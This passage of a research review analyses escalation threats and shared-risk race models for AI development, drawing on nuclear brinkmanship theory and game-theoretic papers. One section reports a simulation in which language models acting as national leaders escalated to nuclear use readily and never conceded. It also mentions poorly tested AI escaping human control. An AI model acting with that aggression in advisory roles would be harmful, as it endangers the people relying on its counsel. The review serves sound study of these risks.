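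The low success rate of nuclear threats may not carry over to AI races, for two reasons. First, Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear threats lack credibility partly because coercers rarely have enough at stake, and the challenger's own survival was not in question in any of the failed cases. A government that expects the winner of an AI race to dominate every other country may think its survival is in question, and may accept far more risk. Second, using nuclear weapons would seldom have helped the challenger get what it wanted. For example, the United States could not have found Osama bin Laden in 2001 by dropping nuclear bombs on Afghanistan. Cutting safety tests, in contrast, helps a developer in a race because it saves time.

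### Accidents, anger and the decision to escalate

Schelling thought that the element of chance in a threat had to come from outside the threatener's control. Pauly and McDermott object that no accident in a nuclear crisis can start a nuclear war by itself. Even if a weapon went off by mistake, a leader would still have to decide to retaliate. If leaders were perfectly rational, they would never retaliate, and an accident would not frighten anyone. On their account, accidents give a threat its force because nobody can be sure how a frightened, angry or humiliated person will respond.

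They identify three sources of chance: accidents, such as a collision between aircraft; imperfect self-control, when a leader panics, wants revenge or acts on a false alarm; and imperfect control of others, as when an officer fires without permission. A leader can increase the danger from accidents by moving forces closer to the enemy or by giving officers more freedom to use their weapons.

Common errors of judgment make these dangers worse. Leaders tend to overestimate their control over events, so they may take a risky step believing they can stop in time. They also tend to see a rival government as more united than it is. For example, an American president might have mistaken a local Soviet commander's action for an order from Moscow and responded as if Soviet leaders had intended it as a signal.

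A leader's own temper is hard to use as a threat, as Richard Nixon discovered during the Vietnam War. Under what he called his "madman theory", he wanted North Vietnam to believe that he was so obsessed with communism that he might do anything. In 1969, 18 American bombers carrying nuclear weapons flew toward Soviet airspace and turned away at the last minute. The flights did not persuade the North Vietnamese and gained Nixon nothing. An official who worked on the peace talks later said the North Vietnamese saw that Nixon was trying to surprise them, but that he was also withdrawing his troops, so his "stick" was getting smaller. The flights also created a real danger, as two of the bombers flew so close together that a classified report later called the operation unsafe.

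Every threat includes an assurance that the leader making it will stop once he gets what he wants, but a rival who thinks he is truly irrational has no reason to believe it. The head of an AI company who cultivated a reputation for recklessness would face both of Nixon's problems. Rivals would suspect an act if they saw the company still buying insurance and testing its products. If they did believe the act, they would not trust the company to resume its safety work.

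Pauly and McDermott support their argument with psychological research and historical examples, but they do not test it across a set of crises. Emotion can explain almost any decision after the fact, whether escalation or restraint. They also say that their argument may not apply outside nuclear crises.

In an AI race, leaders' self-control would matter more for some dangers than for others. If one government sabotaged another's project, the victim's leaders would have to decide whether to retaliate, and anger could strongly affect their decision. But if a poorly tested AI system escaped human control, it could cause a disaster without any leader deciding to escalate, and the developer's self-control after the accident might be no protection. Judgment would matter earlier, when the developer decided whether to continue after a near miss.

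### Nuclear crises played by AI models

Real nuclear crises are rare, so researchers also study simulated ones. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. Nine games had no deadline other than a 40-turn limit, and the other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

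On each turn, a model assessed the crisis and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intended action and chose its actual one, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender through diplomatic protests and conventional attacks to full-scale nuclear war.

The simulation also included accidental escalation. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the mildest of which was announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, the program had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with one up to three steps more severe. Only the side whose action was replaced knew that the escalation was accidental.

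Threats in these games seldom made the other side back down. After one model took a nuclear-level action, its opponent de-escalated 25 percent of the time, or 18 percent if the model had actually used nuclear weapons or done something more severe. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, and no model chose one. In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets on or near the battlefield.

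Full-scale nuclear war occurred three times in the simulated crises, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action and an accident escalated it to full-scale war, which is the kind of loss of control that Schelling had in mind. GPT-5.2 had described one of these actions, a series of nuclear strikes on military targets, as "controlled" and "strictly limited".

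Deadlines made a large difference. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, mostly because it held back while its opponents pressed on. With a deadline, it won six out of eight. Its opponents had noted its habit of restraint and often failed to foresee the change. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also described different crises, so other details of the scenarios may have contributed. Still, it makes sense that a deadline would strengthen resolve, because a player has less reason to yield on the last turn if yielding means losing for good. A laggard in an AI race might behave similarly if it thought the leader was about to win permanently.

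Payne also reports that high mutual credibility sped up conflict instead of preventing it. His main evidence is that the game between two copies of Claude ended sooner than the other two games in which a model played itself. Taken together, the three games support this claim less clearly.

| Game | Credibility of both sides | First nuclear-level action | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude against Claude | High | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
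| GPT-5.2 against GPT-5.2 | High | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
| Gemini against Gemini | Low | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

The two copies of Gemini, which had little credibility, reached the nuclear level first. The two copies of GPT-5.2 had high credibility, yet played the full 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signaling. Because each pair played only one game, and each game used a different crisis, nobody can tell whether credibility affected the speed of escalation.

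A related finding has stronger support. Opponents rated GPT-5.2 highly for keeping its word, but in the games without deadlines its statements and actions were usually restrained, so they concluded that they could safely escalate. Powell's model implies the same problem for an AI developer known to be cautious.

The scoring makes it risky to apply these results to governments. The side that took the more severe action gained territory, and gained more when the gap between the two actions was larger. A lead of five points won the game. A game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose full-scale nuclear war on the same turn, so a player that launched one alone could still win. Under these rules, a model that kept escalating may simply have been playing well. The rules also removed much of the reason for restraint that Schelling and Powell assume, because the two sides did not fully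 share the disaster.

Language models also differ from political leaders in having no families or cities to lose, though they have learned from human writing, including a good deal of Cold War strategy. Payne suggests that a lack of fear may explain why the models used nuclear weapons so readily. He cites an earlier study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models and national security experts responded to the same US–China crisis and the models were significantly more aggressive.

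The simulation is therefore more useful for suggesting what to look for, such as the effect of deadlines or of accidents that look deliberate, than for estimating how often a government would yield. It is better evidence of how these models might act if officials asked them for advice in a crisis, but it covers only 21 games, and newer models may behave differently.

War games with human players would come closer to the situation of an AI race. In the role-playing exercise *Intelligence Rising*, people play AI companies and governments. To test escalation threats, such a game would have to let players deliberately raise the shared danger in view of their rivals, and make everyone lose if disaster struck. Even then, players might take risks they would refuse in reality, because a disaster in the game would not harm them.

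### How far the nuclear comparison goes

The nuclear record is small and contains only crises that ended without nuclear war. Payne notes that this could make leaders' restraint look more reliable than it is. It could also make brinkmanship look safer than it is. In some crises, leaders had firm control of their forces and little reason to use nuclear weapons first, while in others an accident or a fear of being struck first could have led to war. An average over all of them is therefore a poor guide to the kind of crisis that a particular AI race might resemble.

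Nuclear weapons were also easier to observe than dangerous AI systems are. During the Cuban crisis, the U-2 could photograph missile sites under construction. But observation had limits. The Soviets also had tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba, and *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* explains that this came to light only at conferences that began in the late 1980s. Because American officials did not know about these weapons when they considered invading the island in 1962, the weapons could not deter them, but could still have turned an invasion into a nuclear war.

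In 1962, the American and Soviet governments knew roughly what a nuclear war would do to them. They had seen what happened to Hiroshima, so neither had to persuade the other that nuclear weapons could destroy a city. No AI system has caused a disaster on that scale, and developers disagree about how likely one is. A lagging developer that wanted to frighten the leader might first have to prove that its own model was dangerous.

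## How much shared risk competitors accept in race models

Competitors can endanger everyone without making any threats. In 1942, scientists working on the American atomic bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans and end life on Earth. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, said he would stop if the chance were above about three in a million. The calculated chance was slightly lower, and the project continued. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, calls such precision "pure fantasy", because the physicists could not be sure they had the right theory of the explosion. But they feared that Germany would build a bomb first, so stopping looked dangerous too.

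Economists and political scientists use race models to study how much shared risk competitors accept when each is only trying to win. An escalation threat would add to that risk, so the models help show how much risk there would be before any threat. Most of them look for an *equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no competitor could do better by changing only its own choice.

### Why a leader cuts its safety work

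Several later models build on the one in *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013). In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The other teams' safety levels do not affect the risk, because those teams never finish.

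A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* is the *enmity* between the teams. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Putting these payoffs into the formula for resolve gives (1 − (1 − *e*)) / (1 − 0) = *e*, so enmity equals resolve in this model. A team with an enmity of 0.5 would accept up to a 50 percent risk of disaster to win, if the alternative were a rival's perfectly safe AI.

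Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.7 and 0.4, both have an enmity *e* of 1, and each knows the other's capability. To match the leader's score, the laggard must set its safety level 0.3 lower than the leader's. Winning is then worth *s* − 0.3 to the laggard, where *s* is the leader's safety level, and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The laggard gives up if winning is worth no more than losing, which happens when *s* is at most 0.3/*e*. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the risk of disaster is 70 percent.

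If the enmity were 0.5 instead, the leader could choose a safety level of 0.6 without losing its lead, and the risk would fall to 40 percent. If the enmity were 1 and the capability gap only 0.1, the risk would be 90 percent.

The leader cuts its safety work because the laggard *could* cut its own, even though nobody has made a threat. The laggard would gain nothing by threatening to drop its precautions, because the leader has already allowed for that. The leader also cannot slow down in exchange for the laggard's restraint, since it can choose only how safely it wins.

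### What competitors know about each other

The example assumes that both teams know everything about each other's capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams know less. In equilibrium, the safety levels are as follows, except that they never go above 1:

- if no team knows any capability, including its own, every team chooses µ/(*en*)
- if each team knows only its own capability *c*, it chooses *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1)
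- if every team knows every capability, the leader chooses its lead over the second team divided by *e*

The first case could arise because a company that knows its own staff and computers may still not know how hard powerful AI is to build or which methods will work. It may therefore have little idea how capable it is.

The table gives the average risk of disaster across all the capabilities the teams might have. When µ is higher, capability matters more to the outcome of the race, and a team gains less by skimping on safety.

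| Race | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Lower enmity and a higher µ both reduce the risk. The race is always safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, which is why Armstrong and colleagues warn that information can be dangerous. When teams that know only their own capability learn everyone's, the risk rises if enmity is high and capability matters a lot, but falls in the second row, where enmity is moderate.

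These results depend on the highest score always winning. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps the same payoffs but adds luck, so the state that performs better is more likely to win but not certain to. The *decisiveness* of the race determines how much a performance lead raises the chance of winning. Under the paper's formula, a lead of 0.2 gives a 55 percent chance of winning if decisiveness is 1, and a 98 percent chance if it is 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state can then greatly increase its chance of winning by sacrificing a little safety.

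When two states learn each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that making capabilities public is less risky than keeping them private, except when the race is highly decisive, meaning that a slight lead settles the outcome. Armstrong and colleagues' warning about public information therefore applies mainly to such races. Some people expect an AI race to be highly decisive because AI systems could speed up further AI research, but nobody knows how decisive it would be.

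If a laggard has to prove its model is dangerous before it can make a threat, the proof may also show the leader that its rival is close behind. The leader may then cut its own safety work to stay ahead instead of slowing down.

### When a laggard waits and when it gambles

Teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose once and cannot wait for safer methods. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models an international race between two states that can wait. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and some chance of moving up a level in every period. It can wait or use any version of the technology that its knowledge allows. The most powerful of these versions gives the state the best chance of winning but is also the most likely to cause a disaster, because the state understands it least. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can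 use it without risk.

Stafford and colleagues value winning at 0, losing at −*e* and a disaster at −1, where *e* is a state's enmity, so enmity again equals resolve. They assume that *e* is below 1, which means that both states would rather lose the race than suffer the disaster.

A simplified calculation shows when a laggard gambles. Suppose a state at level 1 expects to lose if it waits. If it uses its technology now, it has a 20 percent chance of winning, a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, and a 70 percent chance of failing harmlessly and then losing. If *e* is the state's enmity, waiting is worth −*e* and gambling is worth −0.1 − 0.7*e*, so gambling is better when *e* is above one third. With much weaker technology that had only a 2 percent chance of winning and the same risk of disaster, the state would gamble only if *e* were above 0.83.

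A lagging state is dangerous when it hates losing and has a fair chance of winning by cutting corners. If it catches up, it may become more careful, because it can then reach the same performance with a system it understands better. With one set of values that Stafford and colleagues use, catching up cuts the risk of disaster on each attempt from 11 percent to 1 percent. The total risk can therefore be lower when the two states are level than when one is behind.

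When enmity is moderate or the laggard's technology is poor, the laggard waits. The risk then rises if it catches up, because both states start using the technology. When enmity is low enough, both wait until one has mastered the technology, and there is no risk.

In Armstrong and colleagues' example, by contrast, a smaller gap was always more dangerous, because the highest score always won and a bigger lead gave the leader more room for safety. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is behind can still win, or cause a disaster, at any time. Which model fits AI better probably depends on whether a laggard could gain a lasting advantage with a weaker system than the leader's. If it could, a government that has fallen slightly behind may be more dangerous than one that is level.

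A leader that expects the laggard to gamble may use its own technology sooner, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. It might instead share other discoveries in exchange for the laggard's restraint. *The IAEA Solution* models this bargain, but the states in *Safety Not Guaranteed* cannot make deals.

Stafford and colleagues analyze the lowest-risk equilibrium, so real states that fail to coordinate could do worse. They also warn against concluding that other countries should help a laggard catch up, since reducing enmity may work better and, in their model, never raises the risk.

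Some experimental evidence suggests that competitors who fall behind take more risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, and players who fell behind turned to the unsafe option. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a similar game. A safe choice moves a company forward by 1 step and costs money, while an unsafe choice moves it 1.5 steps but adds to the chance that the company will lose everything if it wins. Language models playing this game tended toward extreme policies, while people varied more.

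However, an unsafe choice in these games endangers only the player who makes it, and only if that player wins, so the results may show how people gamble with their own prospects but not how they treat a danger to everyone. Stafford and colleagues find that their main results also hold when a disaster harms only the state that causes it, except that the leader no longer has a reason to hurry to prevent the laggard's disaster.

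### How safer technology can make a race more dangerous

People sometimes respond to a safety improvement by taking more risk, which is called *risk compensation*. In an AI race, a developer that learns how to make a powerful system somewhat safer may release it when it would otherwise have waited or released a weaker one. The added risk from moving faster offsets part of the safety improvement and sometimes exceeds it.

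The table applies the rules of the draft *Safety Not Guaranteed*, with its values for low enmity (*e* = 0.3), to a race that starts with one state at level 2 and the other at level 1. For a state at level 2, each use of the weaker version carries a 5 percent risk of disaster. The first column gives the risk when a state uses the most powerful version it can, and the last gives the resulting chance that the whole race ends in disaster.

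| Risk per use of the most powerful version | What the states do | Chance the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait; if the laggard catches up, both use the weaker version | 4% |
| 18% | The leader uses the weaker version and the laggard waits; if the laggard catches up, both use the most powerful one | 9% |
| 16% | Both always use the most powerful version | 17% |
| 6% | Both always use the most powerful version | 6% |

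Reducing the danger of the technology from 22 percent to 16 percent makes a disaster about four times as likely. At 22 percent, neither state is willing to use the most powerful version. At 16 percent, the laggard is willing, which gives the leader a reason to act quickly too. Once both states are using it regardless, further safety improvements reduce the risk, but even at 6 percent the race is more dangerous than at 22 percent.

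Safety research is more likely to backfire when enmity between states is low, because those states were already being careful. When enmity is high, states may already be using their most dangerous systems, in which case making those systems safer helps. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes wait to share a safety method until it substantially reduces the danger, or work on making a less powerful system safer so that states choose it instead.

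In a draft bachelor's thesis, *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, Currie (2026) models a race where using more AI makes everyone richer but less likely to survive. Survival is least likely when the technology is moderately dangerous, because nobody uses much of it if it is very dangerous, and people can use a lot of it without much harm if it is fairly safe.

Risk compensation could also complicate bargaining between a leader and a laggard. If the leader shares its safety research in exchange for the laggard's agreement to slow down, and the laggard later breaks that agreement, it may be more willing to release a powerful system than it was before the deal.

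It is hard to say how large the effect would be in AI. The model has only three levels of knowledge, so the states' behavior changes in sudden jumps, and a small safety improvement can move them from waiting to deploying. Real developers would probably adjust more gradually.

### How the most reckless competitor sets the risk for everyone

In the models so far, all competitors have the same enmity. Polborn, an economist at Vanderbilt University, lets them value victory differently. Each of *N* players chooses how loosely to restrict its own technology, *x*, and looser restrictions make the technology stronger. If any player's *x* exceeds a critical point, its technology causes a disaster that destroys all of them. The critical point is the same for everyone, but nobody knows where it is. Each player's chance of winning is its own *x*^α divided by the sum of *x*^α over all players, so α measures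 how much an advantage in strength affects the chance of winning.

A player gets π for winning, 0 for losing and −1 for a disaster. Its resolve, the highest risk of disaster it would accept to turn a certain loss into a certain win, is therefore π/(1 + π). If π is 0.1, its resolve is about 9 percent.

Polborn finds that all players choose the same restrictions in any pure-strategy equilibrium, where nobody chooses at random, even if some players care far more about winning than others. The player with the loosest restrictions determines the risk of disaster, so a player with tighter restrictions weakens itself without reducing that risk. A cautious player therefore loosens its restrictions to match the loosest. Whether everyone can then stop at that level depends only on the player that values winning most, since it has the most to gain by going further.

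If the risk of disaster rises in proportion to *x*, the lowest risk that can occur in an equilibrium short of dropping all restrictions is

*P* = 1 / (1 + *N*²(1 + π/*N*) / ((*N* − 1)απ)),

where π is the value of winning to the most reckless player. The table applies the formula when that value is 0.1.

| | Two players | Five players |
|---|---|---|
| Strength matters somewhat (α = 3) | 7% | 4% |
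| Strength matters a great deal (α = 30) | 42% | 32% |

With two players and α = 30, both run a 42 percent risk of disaster, although neither would accept more than 9 percent even to be sure of winning. Either would be much better off losing a safe race. But neither can escape the danger alone, because a player that tightens its restrictions gives up its chance of winning while the other's technology stays just as dangerous.

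In Powell's model of brinkmanship, the less resolute side gives way, which ends the danger. In Polborn's model, a player cannot end the danger by giving way, and the most reckless player gains no advantage because the others match its recklessness.

Everyone matches the most reckless player only under the assumption that all the technologies share one critical point. If each developer's system could escape control for its own reasons, a cautious developer would still reduce the total risk by testing its own system, and it might keep stricter rules than its rivals. Polborn also assumes that loosening restrictions costs nothing. If it required a large investment, players that valued winning much less than their rivals might stay behind.

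The formula also gives the best case. Every player dropping all its restrictions is always an equilibrium, since a player that kept some would only be weaker. Polborn, following the economist Jack Hirshleifer, expects players to settle on the safest equilibrium when they can, but competitors that distrust each other might not be able to.

### Whether more competitors make a race more dangerous

Race models differ on how adding developers changes the risk. In *Racing to the Precipice*, more teams usually mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With enmity at 0.5 and the importance of capability (µ) at 5, the risk is 3 percent for two teams and 1.3 percent for five. In that case, only teams with low capability take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

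Polborn's table goes further, because two players are the worst case as long as the benefit of winning is no greater than the harm from a disaster. With many rivals, a player that loosens its restrictions slightly is unlikely to beat all of them, so it gains less, while the harm from a disaster stays the same.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting a fixed amount of resources among more firms raises both total speed and the chance that AGI, once it arrives, is disastrous, so mergers can help in some circumstances. When the market is large enough, firms race even though AGI has a negative expected value for them. This matches Polborn's earlier result that players can accept risks that leave all of them worse off.

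The two models disagree largely because they make different assumptions about what a firm gives up when it speeds up. In Polborn's 2025 model, the only downside of looser restrictions for the player is the added risk. In the 2026 model, chips and engineers used to increase speed are unavailable for safety. The 2026 assumption seems closer to how AI companies work, though a company that drops a test to save time is making the kind of choice described in the 2025 model.

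### How fast competitors race

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) quantifies the difference between racing and following a common rule. In the paper's model, three AI labs each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making their AI systems more capable. The danger rises as the systems improve and as they improve faster, and it falls as the labs learn more about safety. Slowing down gives the labs more time to learn but also means spending longer with dangerous systems.

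The model covers the period between an AI that automates programming for AI research and one that outperforms human scientists in every field. When labs race, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If the labs all followed a rule that maximized their joint payoff, it would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4 percent.

The labs race for two reasons. Each wants to win the commercial prize, and each ignores the harm its speed does to the others' prospects. Gan finds that removing the contest for the prize first would close more than 90 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25 percent instead of 75, this step would close 69 percent. The contest accounts for less of the gap if the other cause is removed first.

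The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan sets the strength of the contest so that the labs choose that speed. The calculation therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be for labs to race that fast, and these figures are not forecasts. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, no strength of contest would lead labs to choose the assumed speed.

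Gan's result on unilateral restraint is probably more useful for judging threats. If one lab adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only partly, and the risk falls much less than under a common rule. Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so in the model it does not slow the race.

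Labs in Gan's model choose one pace and keep it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms switch at any time to any speed from 0 (a complete pause) to 1. A safety threshold advances at a fixed speed *g* below 1. When the more advanced firm is above the threshold, a disaster can strike at any moment and end both firms' profits.

A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at rate β. Suppose the hazard above the threshold is constant and safety advances at a fraction *g* of the maximum speed. If the hazard is greater than (1 − *g*)(α − β), both firms do better by advancing together at the speed of safety than by racing forever. For example, if α − β is 0.1 and *g* is 0.4, advancing together is better for both when the yearly hazard is above 6 percent. Below that, the extra profit from racing outweighs the danger to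 the firms themselves, though not necessarily the danger to everyone else.

A firm may want to race even when both firms would be better off showing restraint, because it would profit from a lead. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only outcome when the danger is low enough, and that firms will not race forever when it is high enough. In between, either racing or restraint can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. By contrast, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which the size of the shared disaster does not affect the choice.

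Fudenberg and Koh also differ from Armstrong and colleagues on the effect of information. If firms can hide new capabilities until release, a firm that abandons restraint can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so restraint is harder to maintain. Knowing more about a rival may frighten competitors into cutting safety when they choose only once, but if they can respond over time, it also lets them catch cheating early.

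### Raising risk in order to be seen

No competitor in these models raises the risk in order to be seen doing so. In *Racing to the Precipice* and Polborn's main model, everyone chooses at the same time, so nobody can react to a rival's recklessness. The states in *Safety Not Guaranteed* act repeatedly, but they respond only to each other's current knowledge, so if a laggard used a dangerous system and no disaster followed, the leader would behave as before.

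In some of the models, a laggard cannot raise the shared risk while it is behind. A losing team in *Racing to the Precipice* never builds an AI, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model the danger depends only on the more advanced firm. To raise the risk, a laggard would first have to overtake the leader, and it would then have little need to make threats.

Fudenberg and Koh come closest to including a threat. They show that the prospect of mutual racing later can give firms a reason to hold back now, much as a threat to resume racing might support an agreement between governments. But neither firm in their model speeds up beforehand to show its rival how dangerous racing would be, or offers to slow down again if the rival yields.

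A model of deliberate risk-raising would need to let one competitor visibly increase the danger while the other still had time to give way. The competitors would also have to be unsure of each other's resolve, as they are in Powell's model.

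## Whether a larger shared disaster deters a competitor

An escalation threat depends on a rival holding back when the shared danger grows. In some formal models of AI races, a worse disaster makes restraint stable, while in others it makes no difference or even makes a competitor hurry. These results differ mostly because the models use different assumptions about what happens to a competitor that waits.

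### When the disaster outweighs the advantage of being first

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the American research organization RAND, models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one with less effort to reduce risk. Exactly one country develops AGI and gets *A*, while the other gets a smaller payoff, *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. Both countries lose *K* if either accelerates, where *K* represents dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war between great powers.

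Before subtracting that cost, a country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), the added chance of being first times the advantage of being first. If this gain is larger than *K*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If *K* is larger, mutual restraint becomes stable, but mutual acceleration is stable too, as in a stag hunt.

The table gives one country's payoffs when *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.25, so the gain from accelerating alone is 20. The numbers are illustrative.

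| Shared cost (*K*) | This country's pace | Rival keeps the baseline pace | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Baseline | 60 | 30 |
| 10 | Accelerated | 70 | 50 |
| 30 | Baseline | 60 | 10 |
| 30 | Accelerated | 50 | 30 |

In this model, a larger disaster can deter a country from starting a race but not from joining one. When the harm from the disaster, *K*, rises from 10 to 30, a country no longer wants to accelerate if its rival holds back. But if the rival accelerates, the country suffers *K* whatever it does, so accelerating is better than holding back by 20 at either value of *K*.

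AGI may take years to arrive, so Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until it does. In one version, both keep to the baseline pace until one accelerates, after which both accelerate permanently. This threat to resume racing is credible because accelerating is the best response to a rival that accelerates.

Such a threat can make restraint stable even when the disaster is much smaller. Suppose AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, and the countries' earnings in the meantime do not depend on their pace. A country that cheats has the advantage for only one round, so it gains 10 percent of 20, or 2, and exposes itself to the full loss from a race. Restraint is then stable if *K* is above 2, rather than 20. If the rival took five rounds to notice the cheating, *K* would have to be above about 8. Abraham and colleagues therefore stress verification,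 since a country cannot punish cheating it does not detect.

### Why the size of the disaster can cancel out

David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* begins with a race already under way between two competitors that can each deploy AGI. Whichever deploys first pays an investment cost *I*. With probability *p*, its AGI is safe and worth *V* to it. Otherwise the AGI causes a disaster in which each competitor loses *D*. Tan allows the follower a share of the prize but expects it to be close to zero. If the share is exactly zero, going first is worth *pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*, and coming second is worth −(1 − *p*)*D*.

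The disaster costs both competitors the same amount, so it cancels out when a competitor compares going first with coming second. Two thresholds follow:

- going first is better than coming second if *V* is above *I*/*p*, the preemption threshold
- going first is worth more than zero if *V* is above (*I* + (1 − *p*)*D*)/*p*, the survival threshold

With *I* = 1 and *p* = 0.9, the thresholds are as follows.

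| Cost of disaster (*D*) | Preemption threshold | Survival threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1 | 12.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 112.2 |

If AGI is worth 5 and a disaster means a loss of 100, a competitor expects to lose 6.5 by going first and 10 by coming second. It therefore deploys, even though it expects a loss. Tan calls the range of values between the two thresholds the "suicide region". The range widens as the disaster gets worse, because the survival threshold rises while the preemption threshold stays the same.

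Two steps in the paper's algebra need correcting. Its condition for the region to exist contains *V*, which should not appear in a comparison of the two thresholds. If *S* is the follower's share of the prize and is below one half, the correct condition is

*D* > *SI* / ((1 − 2*S*)(1 − *p*)).

When the follower gets nothing, any costly disaster therefore creates such a region. Tan also calculates the region's width by subtracting the higher threshold from the lower one, which gives a negative number that falls as *D* rises. Reversing the subtraction gives a width that grows with *D*, as the paper claims, so its main conclusion still holds.

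Tan infers that a "warning shot", a limited AI disaster that frightens everyone, would do little to slow the race unless it also changed what competitors gain by winning or lose by deploying. One proposed remedy is to share the prize. In the example where the disaster causes a loss of 100, the follower would need to receive about 48 percent of the prize for the region to close.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) builds on this result with a voluntary scheme that would use part of the surplus from the race to speed up safety research. Safer AGI would shrink the region, but if the winner still took everything, only perfect safety would eliminate it under the corrected condition.

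### What the rival does if a competitor waits

Tan's result depends on the rival deploying AGI if the competitor waits. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a side that does not strike first can expect to survive as long as its enemy also holds back, so it has a stronger reason not to strike if war would be more destructive.

An AI race could fall between these cases. Suppose that if a competitor waits, its rival deploys with probability *q*, and otherwise nobody deploys and nothing happens. Waiting is then worth −*q*(1 − *p*)*D*, and the competitor goes first only if *V* is above

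(*I* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)*D*) / *p*.

This formula extends Tan's model and does not appear in the paper. Tan's AI race is the case where *q* = 1, and the nuclear standoff is the case where *q* = 0. The table uses the same values of *I* and *p* as before.

| Chance that the rival deploys anyway (*q*) | Threshold if *D* = 100 | Threshold if *D* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 12.2 |
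| 50% | 6.7 | 56.7 |
| 0% | 12.2 | 112.2 |

The disaster cancels out completely only if the rival is certain to deploy. With even a 10 percent chance that the rival would also hold back, a disaster ten times as bad raises the threshold more than fivefold. Tan's conclusion therefore fits a race that nobody expects to stop, but weakens quickly once a competitor thinks waiting might prevent the disaster.

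If the rival is certain to race, the RAND model gives the same answer as Tan's, because the shared harm cancels out in both. The two papers differ mainly in their starting points. Tan notes that the RAND paper, by Abraham and colleagues, studies the choice before a race starts, while Tan's later paper takes the rival's acceleration as the default.

A competitor can also influence *q*. *Against racing to AGI* argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, holding back should make them somewhat less likely to race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms, the rival's response depends on how much it fears disaster, so a firm that pauses can benefit from its rival's wish to survive. If both sides fear the disaster, making it worse may therefore lower *q* as well as raise *D*.

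The prospect of a shared disaster can deter the leader in a race without deterring the laggard. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models two states that choose between racing, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and pausing to make their AI as safe as possible. A state with a large enough lead can pause and still win, so the prospect of a sufficiently bad disaster can lead it to pause even while the laggard races. The laggard may see the pause as its chance to overtake, an outcome the paper calls "Subversion".

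### When a threat adds to the danger

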